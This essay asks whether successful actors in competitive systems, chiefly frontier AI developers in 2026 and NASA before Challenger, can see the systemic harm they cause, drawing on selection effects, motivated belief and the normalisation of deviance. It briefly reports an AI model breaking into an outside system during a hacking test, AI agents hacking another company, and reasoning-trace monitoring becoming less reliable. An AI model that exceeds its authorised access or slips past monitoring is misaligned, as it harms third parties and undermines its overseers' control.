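# Whether those who succeed in competitive systems can see the harm the systems cause

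## What it means for a successful actor to see or miss a harm

People and organisations that do well in a competition usually know a great deal about it and have the most to lose if somebody slows it down. Sociologists and economists have long asked whether they can see the harm the competition does, and whether seeing it changes what they do. The answer affects how far a society can let banks, oil companies or laboratories regulate themselves.

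In September 2026 AI developers raised the question about themselves. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved the problem of aligning AI systems with human values, or of monitoring them, well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released a new flagship model three days earlier. Within days the heads of five rival developers had called for a slower pace, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, wrote that the people with "the clearest view of how fast AI is advancing" also had "the strongest incentives to keep the race going". The incentives were large. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, went public that autumn, and CBS News reported in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that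 the listing made many employees millionaires and some billionaires.

Axios chose its words with some care, since people can see clearly how fast a technology is moving without yet seeing clearly the harm it may do. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, replied that technology companies have a long history of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts against bills for mandatory outside audits. If Bores is right, the warnings are poor evidence of what anyone at the companies believes. It is therefore necessary to distinguish what people see from what they say and what they do.

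### The system, the winner and the harm

A competitive system is an arrangement, such as a market, a profession or a technology race, in which actors gain by outdoing one another. A successful actor is a person or organisation that has risen high or gained much in such a system, whether by merit, luck or cutting corners. Systemic harm is harm that many actors together cause through ordinary competitive conduct, and much of it falls on others. The definition is limited to ordinary conduct because courts can deal with fraud and sabotage one offender at a time.

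Several parcel delivery companies in a city might compete on speed. They promise next-day delivery, then same-day, and the drivers' schedules get tighter. Drivers double-park and take corners too fast, and more pedestrians get hurt. No manager wants that, and hardly any driver does worse than break a minor traffic rule. But a company that gave its drivers more time would lose customers to the others. The fastest company, which is the successful actor here, probably has the best data in the city on speeding and hard braking, and it would lose the most if the council capped deliveries per shift.

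Saying that "the company" sees a harm is imprecise, because people within it know different things. A driver may know exactly which school crossing is dangerous while the board has never heard of it. For practical purposes, an organisation perceives a harm when the people who decide for it do. In AI, a chief executive and a junior safety researcher who holds shares are both successful actors, but they may know quite different things.

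### From noticing to acting

To perceive a systemic harm, a person has to notice the signs, judge them harmful, and trace them to the system and to their own part in it. Speaking up and acting are further steps. "They did not see it" can refer to a failure at any of these five steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, broke into a real outside system during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic announced only on 9 September that it had identified the break-in, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026), and it then widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. Such an incident can go unnoticed for months without anyone being greedy or self-deceived. The remedy is better logs, automatic alarms and more people reading, some of them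 from outside. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that a coalition of AI researchers found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to a cyberattack in May.

The speed of AI development makes harm harder to notice. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had just left Anthropic, said in the interview Cyprus Mail carried that at the present pace "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". The methods for finding problems may also be getting worse. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less as the models improve.

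**Judging.** Yoshua Bengio had plenty of signs. He is a computer scientist in Montreal whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, and some of his colleagues had argued that the field was building something unsafe. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he played their arguments down. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if they were real, were remote, and that others would find the fixes in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". The result was a motivated belief, one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. More data would not obviously have helped him. What did help was an event he could not explain away, the release of ChatGPT. This is a man's account of his own past motives, in a letter that urges laboratory staff to leave their jobs and join efforts like his,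 so it proves less than it seems to. It is still an admission against interest from someone who had every reason to remember himself more kindly. (Organisations can misjudge signs without any such motive, by getting used to a departure from safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.)

It is also easiest to accuse people of blindness unfairly when the dispute is over how they judge a harm. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* gives three reasons why people who fear the technology go on building it: they are in a race, they believe the benefits outweigh the risks, and they believe nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it first. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could cure most major diseases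 within five to ten years. Someone who believes this on decent grounds, and accepts a risk for its sake, has seen the harm and weighed it differently, though they may be wrong or may have no right to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

A successful actor may see a harm without tracing it to competition. A manager at the parcel company may know that people are getting hurt and think it terrible, but blame careless drivers. Bengio describes something similar in AI. He says each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because it alone would use the result morally. An executive who reasons this way has traced the danger to the race but sees only the other companies as the cause. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, includes Anthropic in the problem. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another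 AI company, Benton wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident that severe partly by luck, and that competition pushes every frontier company (every builder of the most capable models) to underinvest in safety, rather than treating the hack as a rival's blunder. Comparing incidents across companies helps most in tracing harm to competition, and no company can do that with its own records alone.

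**Speaking.** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among those who stayed. They accept that the race is happening, put their heads down and try to do their own work safely, even if they think there is a decent chance of it all getting out of control. If that is accurate, these people have noticed, judged and traced the harm, but outsiders can't tell their silence from ignorance. Coxon's own departure suggests what people can lose by speaking, since he reportedly left about two months before his shares were due to vest. The remedies are measures that make speaking less risky, such as legal protection or somewhere safe to report. Coxon was describing other people's minds, however, and some of his colleagues who stayed did speak in public.

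Pachocki's essay is the clearest case of someone who sees the harm but finds it hard to act on alone. He writes that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Yet he also says OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he does not mean to call a great acceleration the right collective choice, and he asks for safety standards that would bind every developer. Learning more about the danger would do little for someone in this position, because he lacks an assurance that rivals will slow down too. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each actor does better by a course that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. The usual remedy is a rule or agreement that covers everyone. Still, Axios reported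 that OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face attack, so a single company has some room to act alone.

What people want to do, and what they think they can do, can also affect what they see. Bengio wanted to continue the work he loved, and that wish influenced what he let himself conclude. Someone who is sure nothing can be done has little reason to read the logs. So a change that makes action possible may also help people see the harm, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

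Keeping the steps apart matters because people often choose the wrong remedy. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't help if nobody in the company has read the transcripts, and neither do another hundred million transcripts if staff already know and keep quiet. A rough test is to ask what single change would have altered the conduct. In Anthropic's January incident, that change was learning a fact, while for Pachocki it would be a promise from his competitors.

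### Whose harm, and harm or unfairness

If the parcel company's vans crash so often that its insurer drops it, the lost coverage is harm to the competitor, and the injuries to pedestrians are harm to others. The same tight schedules can cause both, but the company has a strong reason to watch for crashes that would ruin it and much less reason to count injured strangers.

Evidence about whether organisations foresee harm to themselves is a limited guide to whether they see the harm they cause others. If organisations regularly fail to foresee their own ruin, despite having everything at stake, something is wrong with their information or judgement, and they probably miss harm to outsiders too. The reverse inference is much weaker, because an industry that overlooks injuries to strangers may be very alert to threats to itself.

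AI can harm outsiders alone or its developers as well. The Hugging Face attack struck another company. The extinction that some developers fear would include them and their families. That may help them see the danger, but self-interest does not guarantee that they will, because the gains from continuing are near and go to a small number of people, while the loss is uncertain and shared by everyone.

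Unfairness concerns the rules of a contest and who gets what from it, whereas harm means that someone ends up worse off. If the council gives one parcel company reserved parking bays because the owner is a friend, the contest is unfair, but the streets may get slightly safer. A fair contest over delivery speed, meanwhile, can injure people for years. Laboratory experiments on winners mostly deal with fairness, partly because an experimenter can rig a game far more easily than hurt bystanders. A winner who thinks a rigged game was fair has shown a bias about who deserves what, but that alone doesn't show that the winner is blind to harm.

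### Four views, and where two of them come from

There are four main views on whether successful actors can see systemic harm. The first is that success keeps them from seeing it, because competition favors confident people and convenient beliefs, and a run of good results gets mistaken for safety. The second, which Benton holds about AI, is that insiders see the harm but cannot stop alone. The third is that insiders see it best because they have the data and the expertise. Bengio concedes part of this when he tells laboratory staff that they have far more information than the public. The fourth is that outsiders see it better, because they bear the harm or have nothing to lose by naming it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, leans toward this view. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and he objects to leaving so much power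 in that executive's hands.

The views conflict less than their supporters tend to think. The claim that insiders see best is strongest when it is about noticing a harm, while the claim that they cannot stop alone is about acting on it. Supporters disagree mainly about how well insiders can judge a harm and trace its cause.

The idea that skill itself can blind people goes back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote of "trained incapacity" in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914). The sociologist Robert Stallings reported in 2003 that he had searched Veblen's works for the phrase without finding it, but Wais gives the passage in *Trained Incapacity*. Veblen argued that businessmen became unable to grasp what industry as a whole required because they valued everything in money every day. He thought their workmen suffered from this less because their work held them less strictly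 to money values. People who borrow the phrase usually omit his qualification that trained incapacity was perhaps not even the chief cause of the trouble. He thought a habitual disregard of everything except money, which convention treated as perfectly rightful, might explain more. In other words, he suspected that many businessmen could have seen the damage but had learned that it was none of their concern. He based all this on general observation, without measurements.

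The critic Kenneth Burke later widened the idea to everyone, describing trained incapacity as the state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example is chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and that come just as promptly when the same bell means punishment. Burke says we need not suppose that the chickens are refusing to face reality.

Upton Sinclair, a novelist who ran for governor of California in 1934, used to tell his audiences that it is difficult "to get a man to understand something" when "his salary depends upon ...". People often credit H. L. Mencken with the line, but Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* finds no support for this. It traces Sinclair's wording to the *Oakland Tribune* of 11 December 1934, which was printing instalments of his book about the campaign. Keyes (2009), in *Ambivalence About Google*,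 had doubted that Sinclair ever said it until a search turned up the words in a 1935 book by Sinclair. The politician William Jennings Bryan made a similar point in 1893 and concluded that, when a man's opinion rests on his own interest, "the only way to deal with him is to outvote him".

Burke's chickens gain nothing from their mistake and could be retrained, whereas Sinclair's man is paid for his, so one has to change his pay or, as Bryan proposed, outvote him. Sinclair's remark fits Bengio's account of his earlier self rather well, if love of the work counts as a kind of salary. It fits the developers of September 2026 less well. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on its own website, under his title of chief scientist, so his job can hardly have depended on his not understanding the danger. It may well have depended on his continuing the research. That pressure affects what he does but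 not what he understands, unless the strain between the two starts to affect his understanding, as Bengio says happened to him.

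## The view that winners are selected for optimism and believe what suits them

Sinclair's remark assumes that a salary changes what a man understands. Competition can produce the same result without changing anyone's mind, if the job goes to someone who never saw much wrong with it. People who see little harm in a practice hold back less from it, and they advance where holding back would lose them customers or promotions. This is selection, the process by which a competition raises some kinds of people and beliefs above others. People who are already competing could also stop seeing the harm, if they start to believe what suits them or become so absorbed in the contest that they no longer ask whether it is worth holding.

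### The least worried company takes the lead

Suppose that same-day delivery will injure 100 pedestrians a year in a city, and that each parcel company there honestly estimates the number before deciding how hard to push its drivers. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 40, so roughly two in three fall between 60 and 140. Companies that expect more injuries give their drivers more time. The company with the lowest estimate gives its drivers the least time, delivers fastest and becomes the market leader. The leader's estimate will on average be about 77 with two companies, 53 with five and 38 with ten. (The lowest of two estimates lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the truth, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54.) With ten companies, the leader therefore believes, on average, that same-day delivery causes little more than a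 third of the injuries it does, even though no company is greedy or self-deceived and the estimates across all ten still average 100.

The example assumes that the companies err independently. If half the variance in their estimates comes from something they share, such as a single consultant's report, the leader of five has an expected estimate of about 67 instead of 53. That seems better, but when the report is wrong, all five companies are wrong, and they can't discover the error by comparing their estimates. AI developers probably share much of their error, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

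The example also assumes that worry alone decides who leads, when capital, talent and luck count too. The leader's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation between a company's lack of worry and its competitive strength. If that correlation is 0.3, the leader of five expects about 86 injuries, and if it is zero, the leader is no more likely to underestimate the injuries than to overestimate them. Where customers pay for caution, the correlation is negative and the leader tends to be more worried than its rivals. Companies also take risks for reasons unrelated to how much harm they expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than participants who were ahead, so the least careful company at any moment may be one that is struggling to catch up.

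This example is closely related to the unilateralist's curse, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out formally. Several agents can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, and each judges the step's value with some random error. A harmful step is still taken if even one agent overrates it enough. Let V be the true value, which is negative, and F the cumulative distribution of the errors. A single agent then takes the step with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a lone agent takes it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

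One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is about whether a harmful thing happens, while the parcel example is about what the winner believes. Both apply in a race, because whoever takes the step that others refuse also gets ahead by it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI, arguing that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then determine the outcome.

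A sufficiently self-critical leader could correct for this. Bostrom and his co-authors modelled the unilateralist's curse on the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overrated the item. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimates. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the losing bidders may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should take a step alone only if its estimated value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two agents could take it, or 1 when four could. By similar reasoning, a parcel company that leads nine others purely because of its low injury estimate, and has nothing else to go on, should add about 62 injuries to that estimate. Its managers would have to accept that they are ahead because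 they were wrong, and most companies would be reluctant to explain their success that way.

The least worried actor is not always wrong. The arithmetic assumes that the group is right on average. If the five parcel companies had overestimated the injuries by 60 on average, the leader's expected estimate would be about 113, much nearer the truth than the others'. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a historical case for the maverick, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. They reply that people may remember the successes better. Settling the question would require counting the failures, which is difficult because they have been forgotten.

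Selection can also work inside a company, as worried people resign and calmer people take their places. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February, seven months before Coxon did, warning that the "world is in peril". But the AI companies fit poorly with the idea that competition removes everyone who sees the harm. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads work on alignment science, though he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included people in some of the most senior positions in the field, such as Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared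 Kaplan, and John Schulman, chief scientist of another developer, Thinking Machines.

Competition may instead have selected for the belief that Bengio finds in every American company, that only its own people can be trusted to get there first. Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in the stakes, but that people at Anthropic hold this belief while understanding the stakes well. Someone can think a technology is extremely dangerous and still race to build it if they distrust their rivals enough. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a report on a Chinese technology site, describes an open letter from December 2026 by Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He wrote that Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it does not trust others to lead, and he feared that this gave the company an institutional incentive to keep thinking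 badly of OpenAI. That low opinion may be correct, but it is also useful to the people who hold it, and motivated beliefs start from that kind of usefulness.

### How denial spreads through a group

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines when believing something because it is comfortable spreads from one person to another. In the model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same news, which is either good or bad. Each member decides whether to accept bad news or put it out of mind, and then whether to keep putting effort into the project. Each member's share of the final payout depends partly on his own effort and partly on everybody else's.

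Denial is tempting because people feel hope or dread while they wait for the project to pay out. Bénabou gives these feelings a weight, s. Denial preserves hope but leads to a bad decision. It can preserve only so much hope, because the members know they tend to suppress bad news. Someone who always suppresses it learns nothing from remembering no bad news, so he can't rate the project's odds higher than he did at the start.

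Some invented figures that satisfy the model's conditions illustrate this. The news had an 80% chance of being good, but it has just come in and is bad. If everyone works, each member gains 10 from a sound project and loses 10 from a bad one. His own effort accounts for 40% of this gain or loss, and other people's effort for 60%. Working reduces his payoff by 1, and s is 0.45.

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
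|---|---|---|
| The member accepts it | 0 | −8.7 |
| The member denies it | −0.5 | −8.3 |

If his colleagues accept the news, they stop work, and a member who accepts it too loses nothing. If he denied it, he would carry on alone, lose 5 from his effort and his own part of the damage, and gain only 4.5 from pleasant hope, so he accepts it. If his colleagues deny the news, they carry on, and he loses 6 whatever he does, plus another 2.7 from dread if he accepts the news. Denial still loses him 5, but it replaces 2.7 of dread with 2.7 of hope, a gain of 5.4, so he denies it too. Because each member does what his colleagues do, both acceptance and denial sustain themselves, even though every member is better off when all accept the news (0) than when all deny it (−8.3).

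Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion, and it depends on whether other people's denial hurts. Write θH and θL for the project's value after good and bad news, q for the chance of good news, and 1 − α for the part of a member's payoff that depends on others. For some range of s, both states of the group can last if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The left side is the appeal that good news would have for a member anyway. The right side is the damage he suffers from the others' delusion, which he can avoid thinking about only by joining it. In the example, 4 is less than 6. If θL is positive, the inequality fails and the effect reverses. A team-mate who won't admit that the match is lost keeps running, which helps everyone, so the others find the bad news less painful and easier to face. Bénabou calls this optimism group morale and thinks it can be worth having.

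Closely tied fates and few exits make harmful denial more likely, and so do new technologies with a generally good return and a small chance of disaster. Rank matters as well. A worker may lose his job if the manager invests foolishly, whereas the manager loses little if the worker tries too hard, so the worker has more reason to take over the manager's view of the world than the manager has to take over his. If selection has already put an unworried person at the top, the people below have a reason to stop worrying too. (Bénabou also mentions a simpler explanation from other research, that leaders with a strong vision attract staff who already agree with them.)

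The model assumes that the damage falls on members of the group, which greatly limits how well it applies to systemic harm. Injuries to pedestrians do not affect the payoff of a manager at a parcel company, so a colleague's denial of those injuries does not worsen his prospects and give him a reason to deny them too. He may still deny them out of guilt, or copy his colleagues for other reasons. The model fits better where the danger would also hit the people causing it, as with the extinction some AI developers fear, and it can apply between companies as well as within them. If one laboratory's recklessness could kill a rival's staff, the rival's staff have more to dread and more to gain from not thinking about it.

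Bénabou cited experiments in which people responded less to bad news about their own intelligence or looks than to good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The tendency is therefore fairly well established in individuals. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief in a whole firm or market, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries for those.

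### Bengio's account of his own reasoning

Bengio has described his change of mind twice. He admitted to motivated reasoning in the second account, the letter of October 2026. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, has more detail and a rather different emphasis. In it, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people might lose control of advanced AI. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to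 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Much of this reads like a scientist changing his mind because the facts had changed. Someone who sincerely expects a danger in a hundred years can reasonably leave it to others, then become alarmed when he expects it in ten. The strongest sign of a motive, if there was one, is that he followed Russell's argument and changed nothing in response. His search for ChatGPT's failures might also suggest a motive, but a good researcher would look for failures in a new system anyway. The reassuring arguments he accepted were common among his colleagues, as Bénabou's model would predict, but they might also have been common because they were decent arguments at the time. He gives the motive more weight in the later letter, which he wrote to persuade, than in the earlier essay.

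A single confession like this can show that expertise is not enough, since Bengio had both the expertise and Russell's argument, but it cannot show how common this is. More confessions would not help much, because they come only from people whose comfortable belief broke down. Those whose calm was justified have nothing to confess, and those who are still deceiving themselves don't know it. In 2023 Bengio wrote that bias was most likely still affecting his thinking, and he asked people on both sides of the argument to consider the same possibility.

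### Taking the game for granted

Burke's chickens had no motive for misreading the bell, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described something similar among people who compete. In *An Invitation to Reflexive Sociology*, by Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992), he compares a social field, such as art, politics or business, to a game. Craig Calhoun explains in *Pierre Bourdieu* that Bourdieu was thinking of a serious athlete's total involvement in a match rather than of a pastime. Bourdieu calls the players' investment in the game illusio, from the Latin word for a game. They oppose one another, sometimes ferociously, but only because they agree that the stakes are worth fighting over. He calls this shared belief doxa. People accept it by playing, without deciding to, and it "escapes questioning".

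Parcel managers argue about routes and vans, but not about whether everyday items such as socks need to arrive the same afternoon, and anyone who seriously wondered about that would probably have gone into another trade. Unlike the deniers Bénabou describes, these managers are not suppressing an unwelcome thought. More information would not necessarily help, since they would use better data on hard braking to plan faster routes.

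Zarkesh says he described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there, so he had already noticed that people thought alike. He had not grasped that their shared distrust might be turning the company's most important potential partners into enemies, and he now urges former colleagues to get out and talk to people elsewhere in the industry. This is close to what Bourdieu describes, although the people Zarkesh has met since leaving may have changed his view as much as his distance from the game did.

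People who absorb their employer's assumptions do not necessarily become complacent. David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three years. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that it is hard to work somewhere for that long without taking on many of its assumptions. By the same account, Robinson arrived sceptical of both AI enthusiasts and doomsayers but left unable to dismiss the arguments for catastrophic risk, so if he absorbed an assumption at OpenAI, it was an alarming one.

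Doxa is also hard to test. Managers who never discuss whether the contest is worthwhile may take its worth for granted, but they may equally have thought about it and decided that it is, or be afraid to raise the question. Bourdieu says players can also try to change the rules, wholly or in part. Pachocki is trying to do this when he asks for standards that bind every developer, though he still intends to keep OpenAI at the frontier.

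### Objections

Optimism may come from success rather than cause it. Bénabou describes a study in which Choi and Lou followed a large number of mutual fund managers and measured their confidence by how far their active trading took them from the market index. The managers traded more actively after a good year but did not pull back correspondingly after a bad one. High past returns also predicted worse risk-adjusted returns later, so the extra confidence was costing money. Winning had made these managers overconfident. An outsider who looks only at the people on top cannot tell this apart from selection without knowing how confident they were before they started winning. A company can counter selection by promoting more worried people, but if success causes the optimism, they too will need watching after a few good years.

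Competition can also punish false beliefs, and economists usually expect it to. A parcel company that underestimates its repair bills will set its prices too low and go out of business. Bénabou finds the same effect in asset markets, where every deluded investor who keeps buying drives the eventual price down further and so increases the others' losses. But he also finds that this effect can fail, because investors who already hold a lot of an asset they cannot easily sell have a large loss to admit, and the worse the coming crash, the more they want to avoid admitting it. The difficulty with systemic harm is plainer, since a parcel company that underestimates the danger it poses to pedestrians may still do well. This supports the claim that competition leaves successful people's mistakes about harm to others uncorrected, which is narrower than the claim that success makes them blind.

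The most troubling objection is that anyone can use the argument to dismiss any insider. An executive who says a product is safe has an interest in saying so, but one who says it is dangerous can be accused of self-interest too. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AI was dangerous, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused him of fear-mongering to win regulation that would suit his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. After Coxon resigned, former employees and campaigners were dismissed in the same way. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks claiming that tracing the funding would show worries about AI to be a manufactured campaign. He agrees that well-funded groups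 are promoting those worries and deserve scepticism, but finds that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests are behind much of the backlash.

An argument that discredits the reassuring executive and the alarmed one equally cannot show which of them is right. A motive is a good reason to check someone's claim against, say, incident records or what the same person said before the money arrived. But it is not a reason to think the claim false, because whether anyone can control AI systems does not depend on the speaker's job. On motives alone, one could have dismissed Bengio before 2023 because he loved his research, and could dismiss him now because he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million.

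## The view that a run of success hides danger from organisations

Sociologists who study accidents have found many people who missed a danger while honestly looking for it. Most were capable, and some were employed to find faults. Distrusting their motives does little to explain why they missed it. The sociologists instead point to how an organisation divides up its work and what its staff learn from the days when nothing goes wrong.

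A parcel company might forbid vans to go out with tyre tread below a certain depth. One busy December, a depot manager sends out a van with tyres slightly below the limit because sixty parcels would otherwise be late, and nothing happens. By spring the depot does it every week. The staff have concluded from a few hundred uneventful trips that the rule was stricter than necessary, without ever deciding to risk anyone's life, and they may now think a driver who refuses such a van is being difficult. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

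*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mechanisms that recur in research on such accidents. Production pressure means that a delay has immediate drawbacks, so whoever wants one has to justify it. False assurance from past success means treating each trip without a crash as evidence that the tyres are fine. Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, comes from the division of labour. The depot manager knows about the tyres, while head office sees a weekly count of vans dispatched, though nobody has hidden anything. Outside oversight also tends to weaken. An inspector who has found nothing serious for ten years starts to accept the depot's own checklist, much as American regulators relied on Boeing's staff to certify 737 MAX airliners, two of which later crashed.

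### The amoral calculator

People more often explain such disasters by supposing that managers knew the danger, weighed the likely penalty against the gain and went ahead. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls such a manager an "amoral calculator", a phrase she takes from earlier research on how governments regulate companies. Some managers have fitted this description. Executives who fixed the price of heavy electrical equipment admitted to a researcher that they had known it was illegal and harmful. Ford's managers valued a human life at $200,000, compared the expected deaths from a flaw in the Pinto with the cost of redesigning it, and went on making the car.

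But researchers have seldom checked how common calculators are. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two, though public bodies may differ from companies. Even the Pinto case is less clear than it looks. A leading scholar of the case suggested to Vaughan that Ford's managers may have regarded their calculation as ordinary good business, since everybody in the industry made trade-offs between cost and safety.

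A large enough fine should deter someone who weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty, but it will not deter someone who sees nothing wrong, because that person does not expect to be fined. Vaughan adds that a fine can make matters worse by tightening the budget that created the pressure.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Morton Thiokol built the two solid-fuel boosters that helped launch NASA's shuttle. Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them against burning gas, the second as a backup in case the first failed.

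NASA had early warning of problems with the joint. In a 1977 pressure test, it opened slightly where the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo when it investigated the disaster in 1986.

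On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rings. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had built up, so that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, but officials waived that requirement for this joint in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

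When a flight in February 1984 came back with more erosion, Thiokol's engineers had already traced the damage to holes in the putty that shielded the rings. They had calculated that a jet of gas through such a hole could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the laboratory a ring missing 0.095 inches still held. They treated the difference as a margin of safety, and at the end of March NASA's senior officials approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

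Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to this sort of margin. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the designers never meant the beam to crack. Allinson (1998) quotes the passage in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*.

One of NASA's precautions probably made the erosion worse. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air between the rings, and from February 1984 they used at least twice the earlier pressure. The higher pressure seems to have opened more holes in the putty. According to the commission's table of flights, the segment joints showed damage or heat marks on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen.

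After gas reached a second ring in another joint in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials at the top of the launch chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Vaughan explains all this without blaming anyone for wrongdoing. The engineers expected some damage because the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and each one flew repeatedly. When they found erosion, they looked for a local cause, fixed it, and often saw no erosion on the next flight. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she describes the signals as mixed at first and finally as routine, so frequent that the damage seemed to show the machine was behaving as predicted. The engineers knew that the joints were working but did not know why.

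Production pressure kept them from finding out. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, and a long halt for tests would have wrecked the schedule. Reviewers from outside the booster group questioned its engineers aggressively before every flight, but with 60 million parts in the shuttle, they could only challenge the analysis the group gave them. NASA's internal safety offices got their money from the organisation they were checking, and its outside safety panel visited too rarely to catch the trend.

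The commission's table only partly supports Vaughan's claim that most launches had no booster anomalies. The claim is true of the joints between segments, but not when the joints around the nozzle and igniter are also counted. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 came back with erosion, soot or heat marks somewhere. By then the evidence was no longer mixed, and it can only have looked harmless because people were used to it.

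The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman, working from past performance, put it at about 1 in 100. At Feynman's figure, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 79% of the time (0.99^24). Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore have ended up only 56% confident in NASA's. Even at a risk of 1 in 25, such a run would happen 38% of the time.

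### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the launch site the next morning. In the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the joints were at 53°F (12°C), and soot blew past the first ring in two of them. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and that evening 34 people at three sites joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

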